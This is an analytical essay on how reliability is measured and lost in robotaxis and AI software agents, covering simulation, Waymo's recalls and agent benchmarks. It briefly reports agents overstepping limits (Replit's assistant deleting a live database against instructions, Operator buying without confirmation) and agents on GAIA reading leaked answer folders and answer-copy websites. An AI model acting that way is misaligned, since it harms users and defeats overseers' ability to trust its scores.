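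Waymo (2026) has built its newest simulator, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can start from a recorded drive, a dashcam video or a written description, and set the weather, the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. The model generates matching camera images and lidar data (laser distance measurements). Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded drive produce broken images when the tested car strays too far from the original route. Waymo says its model avoids this, so engineers can test whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead.

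Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, the simulator can depict events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Simulation also covers far more miles than the fleet drives. Waymo says its critic examines tens of billions of simulated miles, and 20 billion would be 74 times its driverless total on the road. If a simulated mile exposed faults as well as a road mile, those 20 billion miles would add 1.9 nines under the k/t law.

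A simulator can expose only the failures it reproduces. Suppose 90 percent of a car's failures come from situations the simulator depicts faithfully. Unlimited simulation could then remove at most 90 percent of the failures, a gain of one nine, and the rest would fall only as fast as road miles reveal them. With 99 percent coverage, the gain would be at most two nines. Simulation therefore provides a one-time gain that depends on its coverage, and engineers can extend that coverage only by learning what the simulator is missing.

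Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also says in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA safety adviser, objects to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them, which she calls "the ultimate in hubris". Waymo pointed to its crash record in reply, but that record reflects the company's whole development process, including road testing, so it is weak evidence for the simulator alone. Waymo also writes that driving without a human reveals situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

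A generated scene also shows whether a car can cope with an event, but not how often the event occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use Adams's study of IBM software to show why frequency matters. More than 60 percent of the faults in that study each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 1,000 of them would prevent as many failures as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A team that tests strange scenarios could therefore find and repair many faults without making the system noticeably more reliable. Zhao and colleagues conclude from their models that neither testing chosen scenarios nor driving ordinary miles is always better.

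### Comparing simulated results with real ones

Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, told Axios that its simulator scored 99.7 percent for realism, based on its own method of pairing simulated and real drives. Even if the score is accurate, it is weak evidence that the simulator reproduces rare failures correctly. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so a simulator could match it closely and still be wrong about the one mile in a million that ends in a crash.

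In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulated outcomes with those on a test track. They built a digital copy of part of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian hesitated while crossing. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. They then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy.

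Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were unsafe on the track, including one collision. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3 percent were safe on the track. The samples may have been very small, since 5 of 8 and 14 of 15 would give these percentages. False alarms waste testing time, but unsafe cases that pass in simulation matter more for reliability. If about one simulated pass in 15 is unsafe, a team that relied on simulation alone could claim little more than one nine in this scenario. Newer simulators may do better, and one scenario is weak evidence about others.

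*Sim2Val* (2025) uses simulation to get more precise estimates from a small number of real drives. The researchers recreated real drives in a simulator, and two measures, one of them the closest distance to another vehicle, had correlations above 0.9 between the real and simulated versions. This let them use a larger set of simulated drives to correct for chance in the real sample. In one test at intersections, 138 real drives combined with 781 simulated ones gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone.

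That is a one-time saving of nearly six times, and it depends on measures that every drive provides, such as distance. If a type of crash happens once in a million miles, 138 real drives would almost certainly include none, so the researchers could not check whether simulated and real crashes agree. By the rule of 30 failures, Waymo's roughly 79 airbag crashes would be enough to test a simulator's predicted rate against the real one, but its three serious-injury crashes would be too few.

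### Making danger frequent and reweighting the results

Testers can also deliberately make dangerous events more common and then correct for it, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a risky cut-in happens once in 10,000 ordinary drives and testers make it happen once in ten. Each crash that follows then counts as one thousandth of a crash. The weighted average equals the ordinary crash rate if the test allows every event that could cause a crash and the testers know how often each event occurs in real traffic.

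Earlier versions of the method worked only for short scenes with few vehicles, because the weights become very uneven when many things vary at once. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by having the surrounding vehicles behave as they do in recorded driving data, except that at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre.

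The table shows how many tests the researchers needed to measure the crash rate to within 30 percent.

| Test | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with reweighting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
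| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, the car crashed once in 6.3 million tests in ordinary traffic and once in about 310 in the adversarial traffic, which is about 20,000 times as often. The speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the crashes carried unequal weights. If all the crashes had counted equally, about 9,300 tests would have been enough.

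Reweighting appears to shift the curve without changing its slope. Shorter drives contain fewer crashes, so the crash probability in the first row is about 20 times lower than in the second, but the speed-up is the same. If the slope had changed, the speed-up would have been larger for the rarer crashes. The comparison is imperfect because the lower probability comes from shorter drives rather than a safer car. In theory, ideal adversarial traffic would need about the same number of tests at any crash rate, but testers would have to redesign it as the car improved. The track tests had much larger speed-ups, but they used a different car with open-source driving software, so they don't show how the speed-up changes as crashes become rarer.

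A 2,000-fold speed-up still more than offsets the extra testing needed to prove three more nines. It helps most with proving a failure rate. The method also produces crashes for engineers to study, though Feng and colleagues left its use in training a safer car to future work.

A check of the method compared 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic with 3.15 million in adversarial traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed, including for separate types and severities of crash. Both sets ran in the same simulator, so the check shows that the arithmetic works but not that the simulator matches real roads. The same check would be impractical for a far safer car, because the tests in ordinary traffic would take too long.

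The weights depend on data about rare behaviour, which is scarce. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common in real traffic as in the data, the estimated rate of crashes from them will be ten times too low. A small sample can miss an unusual type of crash that would carry a large weight. The researchers found that using traffic from one variant of the training method led to an underestimate of the crash rate. The test also covered only road shapes and moving vehicles, not conditions such as weather, and the surrounding traffic was virtual even on the track.

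### Training on the hardest cases

Engineers can change which examples a network learns from instead of changing the tests. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) borrows a risk measure from finance, the average loss in the worst cases. The training program runs the network on a batch of driving examples and corrects it using only those with the largest errors. The resulting driving system was safer in rare events but did worse in common ones.

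Feng and colleagues needed something similar to train their adversarial traffic, because nearly all practice runs ended without a crash. In a preliminary experiment, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and received a reward only when that car crashed. When trained on all the data, the network made no progress. The researchers then discarded the 99.3 percent of time steps that could not lead to a crash soon afterwards, and the network learned to cause crashes. By their theorem, this also removed about 99.3 percent of the noise variance.

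Discarding uninformative data can move training from the last column of the earlier table, where an event that is ten times rarer takes 100 times as many examples, to the middle column, where it takes ten times as many. Doing better than that also requires generating or collecting more of the rare events. If a program draws random batches of 1,000 examples, a one-in-a-million event appears in about one batch in 1,000, however the program ranks the examples.

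Driving data is also too imbalanced for standard corrections. Liu and Feng say that ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods can handle ratios up to about 1,000 to one. The examples with the largest errors may not be the most useful, since they can include faulty labels and events nobody could have predicted. Adding hard examples also brings diminishing returns, as Zheng and colleagues found with side-road scenes.

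### Generated tests and replayed sessions in software

Software teams face the same choice between tests they design and tests drawn from real use. Generated test cases can reach code that customers seldom run, as simulated scenarios do for driving, but they may turn up many faults that hardly ever cause a failure. Replayed user sessions reflect what customers do, so they tend to reveal the faults that matter most. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has formally proved that designed tests are better at finding bugs, and that tests drawn from real use sometimes improve reliability more. Replays let a team check every new version against old failures with little effort, but they contain no situation that users have not yet met. For a software agent, a replay is an open-loop test. If the new version asks a different question, the recorded user's next message may no longer make sense,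 and the team needs a simulated user, who may not behave like a real one.

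## Why reliability falls when places, software or tasks change

Every failure rate is an average over a particular mix of situations. That mix changes when a system moves to new places, its developers change its software, or its users ask more of it, and the system can then lose nines that took years to gain.

### Exposure in a new region starts at zero

Bishop and Bloomfield divide the situations a program can meet into separate regions, one for each way of using it. While the program runs in one region, faults in the others cause no failures, so nobody finds them. When it enters a new region, it has effectively no operating time there, however long it has run elsewhere, and the failure rate jumps. The rate then falls as engineers repair the newly exposed faults. The mean time between failures therefore rises, drops and rises again.

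Suppose a robotaxi has driven 100,000 hours on city streets and 1,000 hours on freeways with a safety driver. Each type of road has its own faults, and the failure rate on each follows the k/t law with k = 5. The company then opens freeways to passengers, and freeway driving makes up a tenth of the total.

| Stage | City failures per million hours | Freeway failures per million hours | All driving |
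|---|---|---|---|
| City streets only | 50 | | 50 |
| Freeways open | 50 | 5,000 | 545 |
| 10,000 hours later | 46 | 2,500 | 291 |
| 50,000 hours later | 34 | 833 | 114 |
| 150,000 hours later | 21 | 313 | 50 |

The car loses one nine of reliability on the day it starts driving on freeways, although it drives in the city as well as before. To get that nine back, it has to drive about one and a half times as many hours as it had driven in its whole history until then.

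The loss is temporary in Bishop and Bloomfield's model. If faults and running time are divided equally among the regions, the program's worst-case failure rate after running in all of them is the same as if the regions had been mixed together from the start. But a company that opens a new city every few months keeps adding regions. The model also assumes that regions share no faults, which is too pessimistic for driving. Waymo's injury rates in Phoenix and San Francisco are similar, which suggests that much of what its software learned in one city carried over to the other.

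Brady and colleagues apply similar reasoning to testers. If a tester runs 10,000 tests on one tenth of a program, that tenth becomes as reliable as it would after 100,000 tests spread over the whole program. With k = 5 for the whole program, the tester would see about one failure in 20,000 tests. A customer who uses all parts equally would spend nine tenths of the time in code that nobody has tested. The tester's failure rate is therefore almost useless for predicting how the program will perform for a customer with different habits. Brady and colleagues also show that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with its results, so the other bugs remain until someone uses the program differently.

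Developers tested the Tropico-R telephone exchange for nine months before it went into service, and early in that period it appeared far more reliable than it later proved to be. Bishop and Bloomfield think the tests probably did not match real use.

### Waymo's expansion to freeways

Waymo's driverless cars began running on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and within six months they were driving into construction zones.

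On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software either failed to recognize the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles with software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may be older than the freeway service that exposed it.

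The 13 incursions happened on only three days. All the cars run similar software, so one road closure that the software misreads can cause several of them to fail. The 13 incursions are therefore not 13 independent pieces of evidence about how often the software misreads a construction site.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway driving on 19 May and began installing new software four weeks later. All its driverless cars had the software by 29 June. Passengers returned to Phoenix freeways on 29 July, ten weeks after the halt, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

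Even after the repair, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame in early November, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too. It is unclear whether the update failed to fix the original faults or the cars had similar faults that had not been found before.

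The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's overall crash rate was still falling. But the company says the recent incursions on US 101 caused no collisions, so the crash rate would not include them.

### Software updates and the school-bus failures

A car can also become less reliable on roads it has driven before, because a software upgrade can introduce new faults. Bishop and Bloomfield apply the limit N/(e × t) to these faults, counting t from the date of the upgrade.

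Suppose a program started with 100 faults, its cars have driven 100 million miles, and an update adds five more faults. The old faults can cause at most 0.37 failures per million miles. After the first million miles with the update, the five new faults can cause up to 1.8, five times as many. The limit for the new faults falls to that of the old ones after five million miles. That would take two and a half weeks at the roughly two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). If a company updates its software every few weeks, some of its code always has so few miles on it that its limit is still high.

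Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million driverless miles when a new software release caused them to start passing stopped school buses. Waymo describes the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

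The failure came from the way an old feature worked with a new method of prediction, though neither the roads nor the feature had changed. Years of safe driving with that feature therefore offered little protection. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known failure happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more common. They installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known failure. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it filed the recall on 10 December.

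The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars in the autumn term, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. School Bus Fleet reports that, according to the district, five of the Austin violations came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

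Violations continued in 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The error was partly human, so repairing the driving software alone might not prevent it. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

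In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the public file does not show the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB's final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, so it may not appear before 2027.

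These figures show that violations continued after the fix, but not that the fix failed to reduce their rate. Waymo drove about 20 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and well over 100 million by the following June. Even if the fix had cut the violation rate to a fifth, there could have been as many violations after it as before.

Comparisons with human drivers have a similar problem. Austin's schools reported thousands of illegal passes of school buses, the vast majority by human drivers, but human drivers also encounter far more school buses. A fair comparison would need the number of times each kind of driver encountered a stopped bus.

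### A language model that got worse at arithmetic

Updating a language model can also cause regressions, where the new version does worse than the old one at some tasks. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Its accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84 to 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve on their even mix of prime and composite numbers. That is a loss of half a nine in three months. Over the same period, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, improved from about 50 to 76 percent on the same test.

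The result also depended on the mix of questions. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. That is a loss of 1.6 nines, more than three times the loss measured after the same update on the other set of questions.

The researchers also found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A person could easily delete the marks, but a program that ran the model's answers automatically would fail. An update can therefore break a product even when the model's underlying ability has not declined.

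Rerunning old tests on each new version catches only the regressions those tests cover. The risk is wider in learned systems because retraining usually adjusts the whole network. Engineers therefore can't simply list the behaviours an update left unchanged.

### Harder work for better systems

Users can hide an improvement by giving a better system harder tasks. Suppose a software agent fails once in 1,000 steps and people use it for 50-step tasks. If the steps are independent, it fails on 4.9 percent of those tasks. The next version fails once in 10,000 steps, so people trust it with 500-step tasks, and it again fails on 4.9 percent of them. On the original 50-step tasks, however, the failure rate has fallen to 0.5 percent, a gain of one nine.

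Whether progress seems to have stalled therefore depends on how developers measure it. Developers who judge by customers' complaints might conclude that months of work had achieved nothing, even though each step had become ten times more reliable. Developers who test only the original tasks would see the gain but could not tell customers how often the agent fails at the tasks they now give it. Both measurements are correct, so a claim about how much work a nine takes needs to specify which one it uses.

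Self-driving companies give their cars harder driving as the cars improve. Waymo, for example, added freeways after years on city streets. Separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets would show how much of any change in its overall rate comes from the roads and how much from the software.

### Holding nines in a narrow operating domain

A company can avoid much of this loss by limiting where and when its system works. In the robotaxi example, closing the freeways would immediately cut the overall failure rate from 545 to 50 per million hours, without any repairs. Companies can also restrict a system much faster than they can repair it, as Waymo's recalls show.

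| Failure | Restriction | Software repair | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | None; Waymo kept operating | Complete 8 weeks after the first known failure | More violations in January and March 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway driving halted the day after the May incursions | All cars updated within 6 weeks of the halt | New incursions and a second halt in November 2026 |
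| Entering flooded roads | Risky places and times excluded the same day | Still in development two weeks later | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 |

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and used weather-related controls to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas the next month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

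A restriction works only if the company can recognize dangerous conditions before a car meets them. Freeways are easy to exclude, but floods and construction zones can appear on any permitted road. School buses are even harder to exclude because they share streets with the robotaxis, and avoiding them could mean stopping service whenever children travel. Conditions can also change in places where the cars already operate. During a power outage in San Francisco, where Waymo had offered driverless rides since 2022, its cars shut down.

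Restricting a system also makes it less useful and can slow its improvement. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas before the November halt. Without freeways, some rides take longer and cost more. The cars also stop gaining driverless freeway experience, which would help reveal faults. Waymo says it will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. This lets engineers find faults without exposing passengers to them, but it adds miles much more slowly than a full service would.

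FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* contrasts driverless trucks, which companies kept to a narrow domain from the start, with robotaxis. Aurora began commercial driverless service in May 2025, after its trucks had driven more than three million miles with safety drivers and delivered over 10,000 loads. Kodiak also drove about three million supervised miles before starting driverless work in the Permian Basin, an oil region in the American Southwest.

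FreightWaves credits this slower approach with avoiding the serious failures of robotaxis, but the trucks have had far less driverless exposure. FreightWaves puts Kodiak's total at just over 750 driverless hours. Even if the trucks had no serious failures in those hours, Kodiak could be 95 percent confident only that they average more than about 250 hours between such failures. Highways have fewer pedestrians and cyclists than city streets, so a good record there would not show that the same trucks could drive safely in a city.

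## Software agents: how many nines they have reached

Software agents have no record like Waymo's, which lets anyone divide crashes by the 271 million miles its cars have driven without a driver. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several failures of real products. Replit's programming assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such accounts leave out the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Estimates of how many nines agents have reached come mostly from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks marked by fixed rules.

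### Success rates on whole tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks like those that support staff handle for shops, hotels, insurers, banks and consultancies. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records and changes them. Before changing a hotel booking, for example, it has to check the reservation, the available rooms and the hotel's policy. A hidden program then compares the final records with the correct outcome, and any missing, wrong or extra change counts as a failure.

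Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best of the 18 models tested, succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts, or half a nine per task. The tasks average about six actions. If the actions were independent, each would succeed about 93.5 percent of the time, or 1.2 nines per action.

Programming agents did worse on a stricter test. For *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), professional engineers wrote 284 tasks in which an agent answers questions about a program, writes tests for it or refactors it (restructures the code without changing what it does). The leading agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in the company's Codex software, met all the essential requirements in 43.5 percent of attempts, or a quarter of a nine. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did so in 41.9 percent.

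Both benchmarks are deliberately hard, so an agent can have more nines on easier work. The figures also don't show how quickly success rates have risen. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with results from the study by Rabanser and colleagues, lists 15 agents, based on models released over about two years, with success rates from 16.7 to 80.0 percent. That rise of 63 percentage points cut failures only about fourfold, a gain of 0.6 nines.

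### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted to measure reliability separately from the success rate, which they call accuracy. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service.

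Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off random word selection, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults injected into a fifth of tool calls, and with reformatted data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They calculated twelve metrics from these runs.

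| Group | What the metrics capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much of its success rate an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures |
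| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, such as charging the correct amount, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Their main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while the reliability score improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by the software vendor causaLens, cites an earlier preprint with 14 models, in which accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03.

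Those slopes are provisional because the researchers later corrected both the metric for consistent outcomes and the software that ran the agents. In the preprint, a task scored zero for consistency unless all five attempts ended the same way. The published range of 30 to 75 percent was therefore the share of tasks with five identical results, so agents had mixed results on the other 25 to 70 percent.

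### Why the reliability score does not count nines

The corrected metric for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The least accurate agent on the tracker solves 16.7 percent of tasks, but it scores 0.80 on this metric, higher than ten of the other 14 agents, because it fails consistently.

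Rabanser and colleagues chose this design because an agent that always fails on the same 40 percent of tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably on 40 percent of attempts at every task. Users of the first agent can learn which tasks not to give it. But because the score gives full marks for consistent failure, it doesn't measure how many nines an agent has reached.

The score also depends partly on accuracy. Its predictability component is one minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (0 for failure, 1 for success). If an agent always reports a confidence of 1, the gap is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, so its predictability equals its accuracy. Weak, overconfident agents therefore lose points for failing. On the tracker, the least accurate agent scores 0.43 for predictability and the top-ranked one 0.84.

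Comparing yearly slopes is also misleading because the reliability scores start high. The lowest on the tracker is 0.69, so no agent could gain more than 0.31 over it, whereas accuracy had room to rise from 16.7 percent. Measured by how much the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks, reliability still lags accuracy, but by much less than a factor of seven. From the worst agent to the best, the shortfall shrinks 4.2-fold for accuracy and 2.4-fold for reliability, or 0.6 and 0.4 of a tenfold cut on a log scale.

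The individual metrics are more informative than the total. The top-ranked agent scores 0.83 for consistent outcomes, which implies that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 18 to 27 percent of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Rewording a request without changing its meaning reduced agents' successes by 4 to 24 percent. Most agents handled tool failures well.

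Agents are also poor at recognizing their own failures. One metric is the chance that an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent scores 0.54. A supervisor who checked only this agent's low-confidence answers would catch few of its mistakes.

One of the safety metrics does count failures per task. It is the share of tasks in which an agent broke no rules, and it ranges from 67 percent for the least accurate agent to 99 percent for the most accurate. That is a gain of 1.5 nines, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, and when only one task in 100 has a violation, the judge's errors could be as common as the agent's. Still, the result suggests that agents can gain nines faster in following rules than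 in completing tasks.

In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that extending their trend in a straight line would give a perfect reliability score in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. This is the constant reading of Karpathy's rule, and they give no data for it. They also estimate that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before the way they fail stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

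### What happens when agents repeat a task

A simpler measure of consistency is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k attempts. Pass@k is the share it completes at least once in k attempts. The table compares pass^k with what it would be if every attempt at every task had the same chance of success.

| Benchmark and agent | Success per attempt | Attempts per task (k) | Tasks completed every time (pass^k) | Expected if all tasks were equally hard |
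|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Thinkingbox, Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Thinkingbox, Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% | under 0.01% |
| SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 3 | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| SWE Atlas, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 3 | 29.2% | 7.4% |
| SWE Atlas, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 31.6% | 3 | 14.4% | 3.2% |

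Agents complete far more tasks on every attempt than they would if all tasks were equally difficult. Opus 5 completed 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts and succeeded in about 36 percent of attempts at the others. Its overall reliability of half a nine is an average over tasks it handles dependably and tasks it usually fails. Succeeding in all 20 attempts does not establish even one nine on a particular task, though, because an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a one in eight chance of doing so.

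Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), completed 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once but only 10.9 percent every time. On the nearly four fifths of tasks that it completed only some of the time, it succeeded in about half of its attempts. Its success rate per attempt was 15 percentage points below that of Opus 5, but the number of tasks it completed every time was less than a quarter of Opus 5's.

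Newer model versions repeat their successes slightly more often on SWE Atlas. The share of tasks solved on every attempt, divided by the average success rate, rose from 66 percent for Opus 4.6 to 70 percent for Opus 4.7, and from 65 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex to 67 percent for GPT-5.4. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance, and they fit Princeton's finding that consistency improves slowly.

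Other failures persist through every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, found that 11 of 13 agents had no task of one type that they solved in all three attempts. The paper interprets this as the same failures recurring. A score of zero alone is weak evidence for that, because an agent that succeeded at random on a third of its attempts would solve only one task in 27 all three times, on average. On another type of task, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either every time or never.

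The work needed to reach another nine depends on this difference. If an agent fails whenever it gets a certain kind of task, the failure behaves like a fault in Bishop and Bloomfield's sense, and engineers can look for its cause. An intermittent failure may have no single cause to repair, but retrying the task can get around it.

### Why benchmarks rarely measure past the second nine

By the rule of 30 failures, a benchmark needs about 3,000 tasks to measure a success rate of 99 percent, and 30,000 to measure 99.9 percent. The benchmarks here are much smaller.

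| Benchmark | Tasks | Expected failures by an agent with two nines | Success rate that a flawless run would establish with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, checked airline tasks | 26 | 0.3 | at least 89% |
| GAIA | 165 | 1.7 | at least 98.2% |
| SWE Atlas | 284 | 2.8 | at least 99.0% |
| Thinkingbox | 507 | 5.1 | at least 99.4% |

Thinkingbox gives each model 20 attempts at each of its 507 tasks, or 10,140 attempts in total. Repeating tasks helps, but it leaves rare situations outside those 507 untested.

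Faulty tasks cap measured reliability at an even lower level. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, which raised the agents' accuracy significantly. Predictability also improved, because wrong answer keys no longer made agents look overconfident on tasks they had confidently solved.

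Faulty benchmark tasks hide an agent's later nines, just as wrong labels did for image classifiers. To measure a third nine, benchmark builders would have to get the share of faulty tasks well below one in 1,000. A benchmark can still rank weak agents when half its tasks are faulty, so nobody needs to find the errors until agents become good.

Other flaws make agents look better than they are. A Princeton team found that its own software stored GAIA's correct answers in a folder the agents could read, and that the names of other folders revealed which benchmark they were taking. Agents often went straight to a website that had a copy of the answers. The team closed all three routes. It also fixed a missing component that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel file. Either kind of error could change a score by more than the difference between 98 and 99 percent.

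Marking can also be too lenient, so the number of nines a software agent reaches depends on how its code is judged. On SWE Atlas's refactoring tasks, each of the eight models compared on the same basic software would have passed 60 to 80 percent of the time if graded only by automated tests. Under the full requirements, which include removing obsolete code and avoiding duplication, the same models passed between 10 and 39 percent of the time.

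Researchers also have little reason to stay with a benchmark once agents do well on it. Rabanser and colleagues expect the field to keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve, so agents will probably remain far from perfect on whichever tests are current. Researchers therefore keep measuring the early nines on new tasks and seldom return to old ones to measure the later nines. Even people typically score only a little over 90 percent on GAIA.

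### Whether driving is a fair model for software

Karpathy compares software to driving because a mistake in production code can do as much damage as a crash. Replit's deleted database supports this comparison, as does Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, and a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's mistake. Rabanser and colleagues agree that reliability is essential for agents whose output takes effect without review. They expect less reliability from tools such as coding assistants because a person checks the output first, and they say this check is why such assistants are widely used despite their mistakes.

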